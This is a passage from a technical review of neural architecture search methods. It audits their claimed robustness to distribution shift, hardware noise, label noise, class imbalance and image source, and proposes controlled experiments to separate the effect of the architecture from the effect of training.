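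NAS-OoD's average accuracy over the four styles in PACS is 84.23% in the main table but 83.89% in the text and appendix. Both tables give the same accuracy for cartoons and sketches, but the appendix has 82.42% instead of 83.74% for art paintings and 96.17% instead of 96.23% for photographs. The lower average may come from different runs on those two domains. NAS-OoD's lead over L2A-OT, the best rival in the main table, is 1.43 or 1.09 points, depending on which average is used.

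NAS-OoD also has the highest worst-domain accuracy on PACS, 77.27% compared with 75.64% for DecAug, so its average doesn't hide a failure in one style. But Bai and colleagues give no PACS result for an ordinary search on its own, so readers can't separate the effect of the generated images from the effect of searching.

Pretraining makes the PACS result harder to interpret. Trained from scratch, NAS-OoD averages 53.80% and an ordinary ResNet-18 averages 42.56%. NAS-OoD's main PACS result is 30 points higher than its from-scratch result, which implies that the main network had pretrained weights, but the implementation details describe pretraining only for the ResNet-18 baselines. If NAS-OoD and the baselines were pretrained differently, the main comparison also reflects that difference.

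### Retraining to isolate the architecture

A single run of NAS-OoD returns both an architecture and its trained weights. The run trains the weights while the architecture is still changing, rather than on a fixed structure. This could help or hurt accuracy under shift, separately from any effect of the architecture itself.

To isolate the architecture, an auditor would discard the weights and retrain every selected network from scratch with one recipe. The comparison needs four groups:

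- architectures from NAS-OoD;
- architectures from the same program, with held-out original images in place of the generated ones;
- architectures from ISTA-NAS;
- random architectures with about as many parameters as the NAS-OoD ones.

The second group matters most because it changes only the validation images, whereas a lead over ISTA-NAS could also come from other differences between the two search programs. All the networks should train on the original source-domain images.

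If the standard deviation between searches is one point, about eight searches per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.5 points. The auditor should also compare each retrained NAS-OoD network with its original version. If retraining removes the lead over the second group, that lead probably came from the original weights.

A further round could add the generated images to the training data of all four groups. If the networks then perform equally well, the generator is more useful for augmentation than for architecture search. An organization could get the same benefit by training its existing network on those images, without running a search.

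Bai and colleagues report that architectures found by NAS-OoD contain more large filters and more dilated convolutions, which spread a filter over a wider area, than random architectures do. They suggest that a wider view helps a network use shape and context. To test this, the auditor should also count these operations in the architectures found by an ordinary search, which may favor them too.

### Fingerprints from unfamiliar phones

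NAS-OoD also includes a test outside the usual image collections. The OoD-FP dataset contains fingerprints from sensors on three brands of phone, and the task is to match them to stored users when the test sensor is unfamiliar. NAS-OoD averages 98.77% accuracy, compared with 93.05% for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 95.83% for MMD, the best competing method. Its error rate is about 70% lower than MMD's (1.23% compared with 4.17%).

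The baselines may have been scored on only 96 images per sensor. All 27 of their accuracies match whole numbers of correct answers out of 96, which is also the batch size. For example, 93.75% is 90 out of 96. NAS-OoD's own figures don't fit this pattern. If the baselines were scored on so few images, MMD's average represents 12 errors in 288 and has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the reduction in error could be much larger or smaller than 70%.

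The controls are also weaker than on NICO, because the fingerprint table has no random architectures and no ordinary search. Bai and colleagues did fine-tune architectures found on other datasets:

| Data used for the search | Fingerprint accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Fingerprints | 98.77 |
| PACS, photographs held out | 98.40 |
| PACS, cartoons held out | 97.68 |
| NICO animals | 94.41 |
| NICO vehicles | 90.73 |

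The network from the vehicle search does worse than the ordinary ResNet-18, so scoring on generated images doesn't produce an architecture that is robust everywhere. Bai and colleagues suggest that the vehicle network may have done worse than the animal network because it is smaller (3.00 million parameters versus 3.25 million). Size doesn't explain the wider pattern, since the networks searched on fingerprints average only 2.33 million. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have kept useful weights from the PACS networks. Retraining all of them from random weights would test this.

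### Why insensitive weights might help

Flatness-based searches need no shifted images. A trained network has a flat minimum if small changes to its weights barely raise its loss. The idea that this could help under shift has some support from the arithmetic of a single layer. Suppose the first layer multiplies an image $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, and a shift adds $\delta$ to the image. The original image would give the same output with slightly different weights:

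$$W(x+\delta)=(W+\Delta W)\,x,\qquad \Delta W=\frac{W\delta x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2},\qquad \frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|}\le\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|x\|}$$

Changing the image by 5% has the same effect as changing the first layer's weights by at most 5%. If the loss stays low for all weights within that distance, it also stays low for the shifted image.

The argument gives only limited support for using flatness to predict shifted accuracy, so the prediction has to be tested by experiment. Each image needs its own $\Delta W$, and a convolution uses the same filter at every position, so a single change to the filter usually can't reproduce the shift across the whole image. A flatness score also averages over random changes to the weights, whereas fog or blur corresponds to a specific change that may be much worse than average. Heavy corruption is also much larger than a 5% change.

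### GeNAS on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A

Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GeNAS*, train a supernet by sampling architectures uniformly, then run an evolutionary search that scores each candidate with its inherited weights θ. They add Gaussian noise to the weights at several strengths, with standard deviations that increase from $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_t$. If $L_i$ is the validation loss at strength $\sigma_i$, the score is:

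$$F(\theta)=\frac{1}{S+b\,L_1/\sigma_1},\qquad S=\sum_{i=2}^{t}\frac{|L_i-L_{i-1}|}{\sigma_i-\sigma_{i-1}}$$

The sum $S$ measures how steeply the loss rises. The last term in the denominator, $b\,L_1/\sigma_1$, measures how high the loss is to begin with, and $b$ sets the term's weight. A high score means that the loss is low and rises slowly.

In an invented example, the noise levels are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.006. One network has losses of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.58, which give slopes of 10 and 20 and a last term of 500. The other has losses of 0.48, 0.54 and 0.69, which give slopes of 30 and 50 and a last term of 480. The totals are 530 and 560, so the first network gets the better score. The last term is by far the largest part of both totals.

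The published ablation also shows that the score mostly measures loss and that flatness adds a little. In the NAS-Bench-201 space, Jeong and colleagues found that flatness alone ($b=0$) had a Kendall's τ of only 0.18 with clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The value rose to 0.60 at $b=1$ and was still 0.58 at $b=16$, where the slopes have little influence.

Jeong and colleagues compared networks from the DARTS space under shift, each needing about 0.6 billion operations per image. The table also lists clean accuracies from their other results and effective robustness relative to the ImageNetV2 line for earlier networks, $1.11\cdot\mathrm{acc}_{clean}-20.2$.

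| Search | Score used | Clean | ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC-DARTS | Validation loss | 74.8 | 62.53 | -0.3 | 3.85 |
| DropNAS | Validation loss | 75.1 | 63.14 | 0.0 | 4.28 |
| SPOS | Validation accuracy | 75.4 | 62.84 | -0.7 | 3.91 |
| RLNAS | Angle | 75.0 | 62.95 | -0.1 | 3.81 |
| SDARTS-ADV | Flatness | 75.6 | 62.88 | -0.8 | 4.24 |
| GeNAS | Flatness | 76.1 | 63.38 | -0.9 | 5.65 |
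| GeNAS | Angle and flatness | 75.7 | 63.32 | -0.5 | 4.37 |

(The angle score measures how far the weights turn during training, as a sign of how quickly a network learns.)

GeNAS has the highest accuracy on ImageNetV2, but it leads DropNAS there by only 0.24 points, while its lead in clean accuracy predicts about 1.1. The differences in effective robustness are too small, on a test of 10,000 images, to show that flatness hurts. But the ImageNetV2 results are also not evidence that flatness helps beyond raising clean accuracy.

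The ImageNet-A result looks stronger. GeNAS leads DropNAS by 1.37 points, almost four standard errors even if the two scores came from separate samples of images. However, ImageNet-A was filtered using ResNet-50 networks, and scores on it start to rise steeply when a network reaches their clean accuracy of about 76%. GeNAS is at that level and its rivals are just below it, so its lead could come from a small difference in clean accuracy. An unfiltered test, such as ImageNet-R or ImageNet-C, would help show whether it does.

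The best control is the comparison with SPOS, which uses the same kind of supernet and evolutionary search but scores candidates by validation accuracy. Changing the score to flatness raised clean accuracy by 0.63 to 0.71 points whether the search used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. This consistency is fairly good evidence of a benefit on clean images. Only one of the three pairs of searches has results under shift, with gains of 0.54 points on ImageNetV2 and 1.74 on ImageNet-A. Testing the other two pairs would take little compute. The comparison also lacks random architectures and repeated searches.

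### FlatNAS on common corruptions

Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, in *FlatNAS*, measure flatness as the average rise in training error when each weight changes in proportion to its size:

$$R(a,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[E_{train}(w+\sigma z\odot w)\big]-E_{train}(w)$$

Here $a$ is the architecture, $z$ contains one random number per weight from a standard normal distribution, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists element by element. With σ = 0.05, a typical weight changes by about 5%. The score averages over 20 draws of $z$. The search then minimizes a mixture of clean error and $R$:

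$$q\,(1-\mathrm{acc}_{clean})+\gamma\,(1-q)\,R$$

The setting $q$ controls the relative weight of clean error, and γ puts the two parts on a similar scale. FlatNAS also limits the number of parameters and trains its candidates with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an optimizer that looks for weights whose whole neighborhood has low loss.

Because SAM could improve robustness without any change to the architecture, Gambella and colleagues also used SAM to retrain the network found by an ordinary search. The table gives error rates in percent. The corruption figures are plain averages, not divided by AlexNet's errors.

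| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 9.61 | 34.58 | 29.59 | 53.93 |
| Ordinary search, retrained with SAM | 8.60 | 31.48 | 29.11 | 50.76 |
| FlatNAS, $q$ = 0.9 | 8.62 | 30.19 | 27.24 | 51.66 |
| FlatNAS, $q$ = 0.5 | 9.34 | 26.58 | 27.74 | 48.71 |
| FlatNAS, $q$ = 0.1 | 9.81 | 35.26 | 31.62 | 56.35 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the best FlatNAS network has an error 8.00 points lower than the ordinary one. SAM accounts for 3.10 of those points, which leaves at most 4.90 for the architecture. On CIFAR-100-C, SAM accounts for 3.17 of 5.22 points and the architecture for at most 2.05. The CIFAR-10 result is more interesting because FlatNAS has a slightly higher clean error than the SAM-trained network it is compared with, so clean accuracy can't explain the lead.

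The result depends heavily on $q$. At $q = 0.1$, FlatNAS does worse than the ordinary search on both corrupted datasets. At $q = 0.9$, it does better than the SAM-trained alternative on one dataset and worse on the other. Choosing $q = 0.5$ after seeing the corruption results is a form of leakage. Averaged over the three values of $q$, FlatNAS has an error of 52.24% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 50.76% for the SAM-trained alternative. An auditor should choose $q$ on development corruptions and then test it on different ones.

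Flatness doesn't fully account for the pattern either. On CIFAR-10, the best FlatNAS network and the SAM-trained rival have almost the same $R$ (2.11 and 2.18), yet their corruption errors differ by 4.90 points. The search that gave flatness the most weight returned a network with a worse $R$ of 7.85. Each setting was searched only once, so the last result may be chance, but chance could also explain part of the success at 0.5.

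Networks with different input sizes were also tested on different corrupted images, because the search could choose a size from 128 to 224 pixels and Gambella and colleagues recreated the corruptions at each size. Pixel noise is finer, relative to the object, in a larger image. Some of FlatNAS's largest gains were on noise. At the mildest level of Gaussian noise, its error was 26%, compared with 63% for the ordinary search. Corrupting the original 32-pixel images once and then enlarging them for each network would give every network the same test.

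FlatNAS used SAM throughout its search, while the rival method used it only for the final training, so comparing them does not separate the effect of the flatness score from that of the optimizer. One more control, a search with SAM and $q$ = 1, which removes flatness from the score, would show whether scoring flatness improves the choice of architecture.

### CRoZe and consistency

CRoZe is a zero-cost proxy that scores a network by how consistently it responds to clean and perturbed versions of an image. The reasoning, similar to that for flatness, is that a network that starts out less sensitive to small changes may remain so after training.

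Consistency alone doesn't show that a network can tell classes apart, and training can change a network's sensitivity substantially. CRoZe was designed for varied perturbations, including common corruptions and adversarial attacks. But among vision transformers, it predicted shifted accuracy less well on average than parameter count did. An audit of a CRoZe-guided search should therefore include a baseline that picks the largest architecture within the same size limit. The audit should train both chosen architectures from scratch and test them on corruptions or natural shifts as well as attacked images.

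### Searches under hardware noise

The noise in a flatness score resembles the noise in analog and optical hardware, which calculates with physical signals that are slightly inaccurate and can drift. An architecture search for such hardware is a useful example of testing across noise levels, although hardware noise is not a shift in the input data.

*LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search for Robust Co-Design of Physical Neural Networks* (2026) describes a search in which a language model proposes architectures for simulated optical hardware. The search uses MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits. The simulation has three kinds of noise, each at three strengths. Crosstalk between neighboring signals, for example, is 0.01 at the realistic level, 0.08 at the medium and 0.15 at the worst.

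The experiment selected one set of networks under realistic noise and another under the worst noise, then tested both without noise and at all three noise levels. Networks selected under the worst noise remained competitive at the milder levels, but those selected under realistic noise did not necessarily remain competitive under the worst noise. The tests used the same three kinds of noise as the search, so the result doesn't show robustness to other kinds. Candidates also trained under simulated noise, so the trained weights may account for some of the robustness.

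A comparison with LLMatic, another search guided by a language model, better isolates the effect of the score. One version of LLMatic used its usual score, and the other used accuracy under noise. The table gives percent accuracy under the worst noise, with the reported spread.

| Language model | Usual score | Accuracy under noise as the score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 47.07 ± 38.00 | 93.40 ± 1.45 |
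| GPT-4.1 | 66.03 ± 14.51 | 91.81 ± 1.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 51.93 ± 23.70 | 92.92 ± 2.09 |

Scoring candidates with noise raised average accuracy by at least 25 points and made the outcome far more predictable. The effect is this large because convolutional layers fail almost completely under strong crosstalk, while shallow, wide networks of fully connected layers keep working. Scoring without noise does not penalize convolutions for this failure. NAS-OoD's gain on NICO may be smaller partly because no common operation in its search space fails so badly under shift.

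### What recent searches optimize

Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri (2026), in *HERCULES*, survey searches that aim at robustness, efficiency or learning a series of tasks. Their main table of robustness-oriented searches has 22 entries:

| Kind of robustness | Searches | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Flatness | 6 | Weights or architecture |
| Adversarial | 6 | Images, altered to cause errors |
| Hardware noise | 3 | The network's calculations |
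| Several types of data, or unseen domains | 7 | The type or source of the input |

Few of these searches address distribution shift directly. Most in the last group combine different types of data, such as images and text, and only NAS-OoD is built for unseen domains. The table lists results on shifted test sets for only one of the six flatness searches, GeNAS. For the other five, it lists results on clean test data from datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so for them "robust" describes the method's aim or the stability of the search. FlatNAS is in a separate table of searches that also limit the network's size or computation.

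The survey also covers some tasks beyond image classification. ERSAM searches for networks that count how many people are speaking at once, and trains them to cope with background noise and different recording devices. Gambella and colleagues list an accuracy of 85.7% and a processing time of 47 milliseconds on a phone. Training includes knowledge distillation, in which a network learns from another's outputs, so we can't tell from the accuracy alone what the search contributed. An audit would train random architectures with the same distillation and time limit, then test every network on recordings from a device absent from both the search and training data.

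HERCULES proposes a separate robustness score for each source of variation, because resistance to hardware noise does not imply resistance to adversarial attacks. Separate scores would also help with distribution shift. If a search combines robustness to fog, new cameras and adversarial attacks in one score, that score could rise when only resistance to attacks has improved, and the gain would look like greater robustness to all three.

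## Testing the search itself on corrupted data

The data a search uses to rank candidates can contain wrong labels, too few examples of some classes, or images from the wrong source. Any of these could lead the search to a worse architecture. To measure the effect, an auditor alters only the search data and keeps the retraining and test data clean.

In published experiments, wrong labels lowered accuracy by anywhere from zero to more than ten points, depending largely on how the search scores its candidates. Slight noise in up to a tenth of the images made no measurable difference, but that experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

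### Why the retraining data must be clean

Chen, Song and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness of Neural Architecture Search Under Label Noise*, changed 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels to a random other class and ran DARTS, the differentiable search described earlier, on the original and the corrupted data. They then retrained each resulting architecture in two ways, which shows how much the final training data matter. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

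| Labels during the search | Retrained on correct labels | Retrained on 60% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.98 | 81.01 |
| 60% wrong | 96.69 | 81.62 |

An auditor who used the wrong labels for both the search and the retraining would see accuracy fall from 96.98% to 81.62%, a loss of 15.36 points. In the notation used earlier, with $S'$ and $T'$ for the altered search and training data, this loss has two parts:

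$$\underbrace{\mathrm{acc}(A(S);T,E)-\mathrm{acc}(A(S');T,E)}_{\text{architecture: }0.29}+\underbrace{\mathrm{acc}(A(S');T,E)-\mathrm{acc}(A(S');T',E)}_{\text{weights: }15.07}$$

Only 0.29 points of the total loss come from the architecture, so the total is almost useless for evaluating the search. It still matters to an organization that can't correct its labels.

### DARTS on altered CIFAR-10 data

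Coalson and colleagues altered 1%, 5% or 10% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training examples, ran DARTS, and retrained the resulting architectures on the original data. They ran each condition five times. The table gives the average test accuracy and standard deviation, in percent.

| Alteration | 1% of examples | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the images | 97.15 ± 0.19 | 97.19 ± 0.04 | 97.06 ± 0.09 |
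| Labels changed at random | 97.05 ± 0.09 | 96.20 ± 0.46 | 96.37 ± 0.47 |

The baselines are 97.20% (± 0.14) for DARTS on unaltered data and 96.88% (± 0.25) for random architectures. To find out how bad a result could get, Coalson and colleagues also reversed the search to find architectures with a high loss. Those averaged 93.46% (± 0.12). The main cell of the worst one had no convolutions and consisted almost entirely of pooling operations.

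Changing 5% of the labels lowered accuracy by 1.00 point, with a standard error of about 0.21, so the loss is unlikely to be chance. Average accuracy was below that of random architectures at both 5% and 10%, but clearly so only at 5%. The gap at 10% was 0.51 points with a standard error of 0.24, which is just short of statistical significance with five runs in each group. Coalson and colleagues fixed the random seed, so their runs may vary less than independent searches would.

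They also tested small image changes designed to steer the search away from convolutions. Although these changes were designed with exact knowledge of how the search worked, accuracy stayed between 97.03% and 97.26%, no worse than with random noise. They suggest that the changes were too closely fitted to the supernets used to design them. The unaltered images, at least 90% of the data, also kept steering the search toward useful operations.

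### What the narrow search space hides

These results can't rule out that image noise removed nearly all the benefit of searching with DARTS. On unaltered data, the search beat random architectures by only 0.32 points, so accuracy would have fallen by only about that much if noise had made the search useless. With noise in 10% of the images, the measured drop in accuracy was 0.14 points, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.32.

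The label result is easier to see because wrong labels led the search to architectures worse than random ones.

The experiment also left at least 90% of the images unaltered, so its results provide little evidence about searches where every image is affected, as when a company collects them all with one faulty camera.

### Why wrong labels can favor skip connections

The worst cell that Coalson and colleagues found with changed labels had one convolution and otherwise only skip connections. The worst cells from the two kinds of image change still had three to five convolutions. These are extreme examples, not averages, but *Towards a Robust Differentiable Architecture Search under Label Noise* (Simon, Koniusz and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern over five DARTS runs with 50% label noise, where the selected cells contained many operations without weights, such as pooling and skip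 connections.

Both teams offer explanations based on how networks fit wrong labels. A convolution has weights, so it can memorize the wrong labels in the training half of the search data. This doesn't help on the validation half and may increase the loss there. A skip connection has no weights to memorize labels with, so DARTS may give it a larger share.

The validation loss can also mislead the search directly. DARTS uses cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the labeled class. In an invented example with ten classes, two networks classify every image correctly. One assigns the correct class a probability of 99% and the other 80%, and both divide the remaining probability equally among the other nine classes.

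| | Confident network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a correctly labeled image | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Loss on a wrongly labeled image | 6.80 | 3.81 |
| Average loss with 10% wrong labels | 0.69 | 0.58 |

The confident network has the lower loss when all the labels are correct, but the cautious network has the lower loss when 10% of them are wrong, even though neither network has changed. If convolutions make a supernet more confident, wrong labels would penalize convolutions.

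DARTS can select too many skip connections even when its labels are correct, as it did in the NAS-Bench-201 search space. Label noise may be worsening a weakness of DARTS rather than revealing one that all search methods share.

### Damage depends on the score

Accuracy is less sensitive than cross-entropy to this problem. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the validation labels is wrong, with each of the other $c-1$ classes equally likely. A network with true accuracy $a$ then has a measured accuracy of:

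$$a_\eta=(1-\eta)\,a+\eta\,\frac{1-a}{c-1}$$

Accuracy measured on corrupted labels counts the correctly labeled images that the network gets right, plus the images where its mistake happens to match the wrong label. With ten classes and 60% wrong labels, true accuracies of 94% and 92% become 38.0% and 37.3%. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.7. With 5,000 validation images, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the search makes more random mistakes in ranking networks. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a ten-class problem, the order stays the same for a group of loss functions that includes the error rate, as long as fewer than 90% of labels are wrong.

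Their experiments fit this in part. They compared DARTS with ENAS, a search that uses reinforcement learning and scores candidates by accuracy. All these networks trained on correct labels after the search:

| Search data with 60% wrong labels | DARTS | ENAS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.98 | 95.84 |
| Validation half only | 96.22 | 96.13 |
| Training half only | 95.42 | 95.84 |
| Both | 96.69 | 95.88 |

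(The "halves" here are unequal: 45,000 training images and 5,000 validation images.)

ENAS lost nothing, while DARTS lost between 0.29 and 1.56 points, but the table has no spreads. The DARTS results are also odd, because wrong labels throughout the data did less harm than wrong labels in one part of it, and 60% wrong labels did less harm than 5% did in the experiment by Coalson and colleagues. Chance could explain both. Chen and colleagues describe the results after clean retraining as comparable and attribute this to the limited search space.

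Replacing cross-entropy in the DARTS search with a loss covered by the proof seemed to help when label noise was severe. With 60% wrong labels, accuracy rose from 83.31% (± 2.88) to 86.24% (± 0.85), but there was no clear gain with 20% or 40%. The networks from both searches were retrained on the wrong labels with the same loss, so the comparison is between architectures, but it applies only to networks that will train on bad labels.

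In *Neural Architecture Search with Random Labels*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2021) gave every image a random label, the extreme case of label noise. They trained supernets in the NAS-Bench-201 space and ranked candidates either by validation accuracy or by angle, which measures how far the weights turn during training. The accuracies of the selected architectures come from the published table of networks trained on correct labels, so they reflect only how the random labels affected the choice of architecture.

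| Labels during the search | Score | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Kendall's τ with true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Validation accuracy | 92.11 | 0.42 |
| Random | Validation accuracy | 80.60 | 0.09 |
| Correct | Angle | 93.76 | 0.67 |
| Random | Angle | 93.45 | 0.51 |

With random labels, the accuracy-based search lost 11.51 points and the angle-based search lost only 0.31. The formula above explains the larger drop. A random label is correct a tenth of the time, so $\eta$ is 0.9 and $a_\eta$ is 10% for every network. The angle doesn't depend on how well the network predicts the labels, but it still depends on training, since ranking by angle without training the supernet gave worse results than random search.

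The 11.51-point loss also shows how much a broader search space can reveal. In the DARTS space, even a search for bad architectures produced a loss of only 3.74 points.

Coalson and colleagues suggest that if DARTS resists altered data, methods built on it should too. The results for different scores make that a risky assumption, and one algorithm on one small-image dataset can't support a general claim in either direction. A brief search found no later study that repeats their experiment. Simon and colleagues come closest, but their main comparisons use the same noisy labels for the search and the retraining, so they don't separate damage to the architecture from damage to the weights. In a separate test, they searched with 50% wrong labels and looked up the selected architectures in a precomputed table. DARTS found better architectures when they added convolutions that inject noise into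 their own input.

### Class balance and image source

Studies of class imbalance mostly look for architectures that suit imbalanced training data, rather than test whether imbalance misleads a search. *IMB-NAS* (2022) reports that an architecture's performance on balanced data does not indicate its performance on imbalanced data. Yao (2024), in *An Efficient NAS-based Approach for Handling Imbalanced Datasets*, repeated the work on imbalanced CIFAR data and reached the same conclusions. To avoid a full new search, both adapt a supernet trained on balanced data. Yao got the best results by retraining only the supernet's final classification layer, with a loss that gives rare classes more weight.

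If these findings are right, the best architecture for an imbalanced dataset may perform poorly when retrained on balanced data. An auditor should therefore decide in advance whether the final network will train on balanced or imbalanced data.

There is better evidence on the effect of image source. In *Are Labels Necessary for Neural Architecture Search?*, Liu, Dollár and colleagues (2020) ran DARTS on three image collections, including Cityscapes, which contains only street scenes. They then trained every selected architecture on ImageNet. They also replaced the usual labels with tasks that need no human labeling, such as predicting an image's rotation. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent.

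| Task during the search | Standard ImageNet | Full ImageNet, 14 million images | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 76.3 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Predict the rotation | 75.8 | 75.7 | 75.9 |
| Restore the colors | 75.7 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
| Solve a jigsaw puzzle | 75.9 | 75.9 | 75.5 |

The rotation row gives the fairest comparison with Cityscapes, because the human labels in Cityscapes mark every pixel instead of naming the whole image. In that row, searching on street scenes did not hurt the result. Restoring colors worked less well on Cityscapes, perhaps because roads are mostly gray. Liu, Dollár and colleagues trained each architecture three times, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.31 points, but each result appears to come from a single search. Differences of half a point could therefore be due to chance.

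The original DARTS cell from CIFAR-10 reached 74.9% with the same final training. The lower accuracy could come from the source of the images, their small size or the different search settings.

### A search for the network that weights the examples

In *Neural Architecture Search of Sample Reweighting Networks for Complex Distribution Shift*, Sugawara, Uchida and Shirakawa (2026) apply architecture search to label noise and class imbalance together. They keep the classifier fixed as a ResNet-32 and search for a second, smaller network that sets the weight of each training example.

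Earlier weighting networks used only the classifier's loss on each example, which works when the data has either mislabeled images or rare classes, but not both. Both kinds of image have a high loss, but mislabeled images should count less and rare-class images should count more. Sugawara and colleagues therefore give the weighting network the example's label and the classifier's internal features. The search chooses the number of layers, their width and which part of the classifier supplies the features.

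The weighting network found by the search raised accuracy from 73.75% (± 0.48) to 77.42% (± 1.62) over three runs on a version of CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels and a largest class 20 times the size of the smallest. The largest network in the search space reached 75.43% (± 1.73), so almost half of the gain may come from size. The remaining two points are too small to distinguish from chance with three runs. The gains on CIFAR-100 were small.

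This search scored its candidates on clean, balanced validation images, so it shows a possible way to cope with bad training data. It doesn't show whether bad data cause a search to pick a poor architecture for the classifier.

### A small audit of the search data

An auditor can test label noise, class balance and image source separately with fairly little compute in the NAS-Bench-201 space, because the selected architectures have published accuracies and don't need to be retrained.

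DARTS is a poor choice for testing search on corrupted data, because it fails even on clean data and leaves little room for corruption to make it worse. A supernet trained on uniformly sampled architectures works better. The auditor can rank its candidates once by validation accuracy and once by cross-entropy to test the effect of the ranking score without training another supernet.

| Search data | Approximate number of images | Compare with |
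|---|---|---|
| Unaltered CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | Random architectures |
| 5%, 10% or 40% of labels changed at random | 50,000 | Unaltered CIFAR-10 |
| Largest class 20 times the smallest | 17,000 | 17,000 images, equal classes |
| The same ten classes from ImageNet, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | 50,000 | Unaltered CIFAR-10 |

The imbalanced condition needs to be compared with a balanced set of the same size. Making classes rare also removes about two-thirds of the images, so the auditor couldn't otherwise tell the effect of imbalance from the effect of having fewer images. If label noise does harm, the auditor can run another round with wrong labels in only the training half or only the validation half to show where the harm arises.

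Each run needs a new seed and a new random choice of altered examples. A pilot should determine the number of runs. With the spreads that Coalson and colleagues found for unaltered data and for 5% wrong labels, ten searches per condition could detect a loss of about 0.34 points, which is slightly more than the entire benefit of searching in the DARTS space.

The auditor should also look up each selected architecture's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C in the dataset by Jung and colleagues. The formula for damage stays the same, with the shifted test data $E'$ in place of $E$.

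A test on clean images can miss a loss of accuracy on shifted ones. In this search space, searches that nearly matched the best clean accuracy still fell well short of the best accuracy under corruption. Altered search data could therefore lead to an architecture that is almost as accurate on clean images but several points less accurate on blurred ones.

Corrupting the search data can also improve the result. Suppose a search on foggy images selects an architecture that loses half a point on clean images but gains three points in fog. Testing only on clean images would make the foggy search data look harmful, even though they produced the better network for a foggy road. Coalson and colleagues tested only on clean images, so their results don't show whether any of their altered searches led to such a trade-off.
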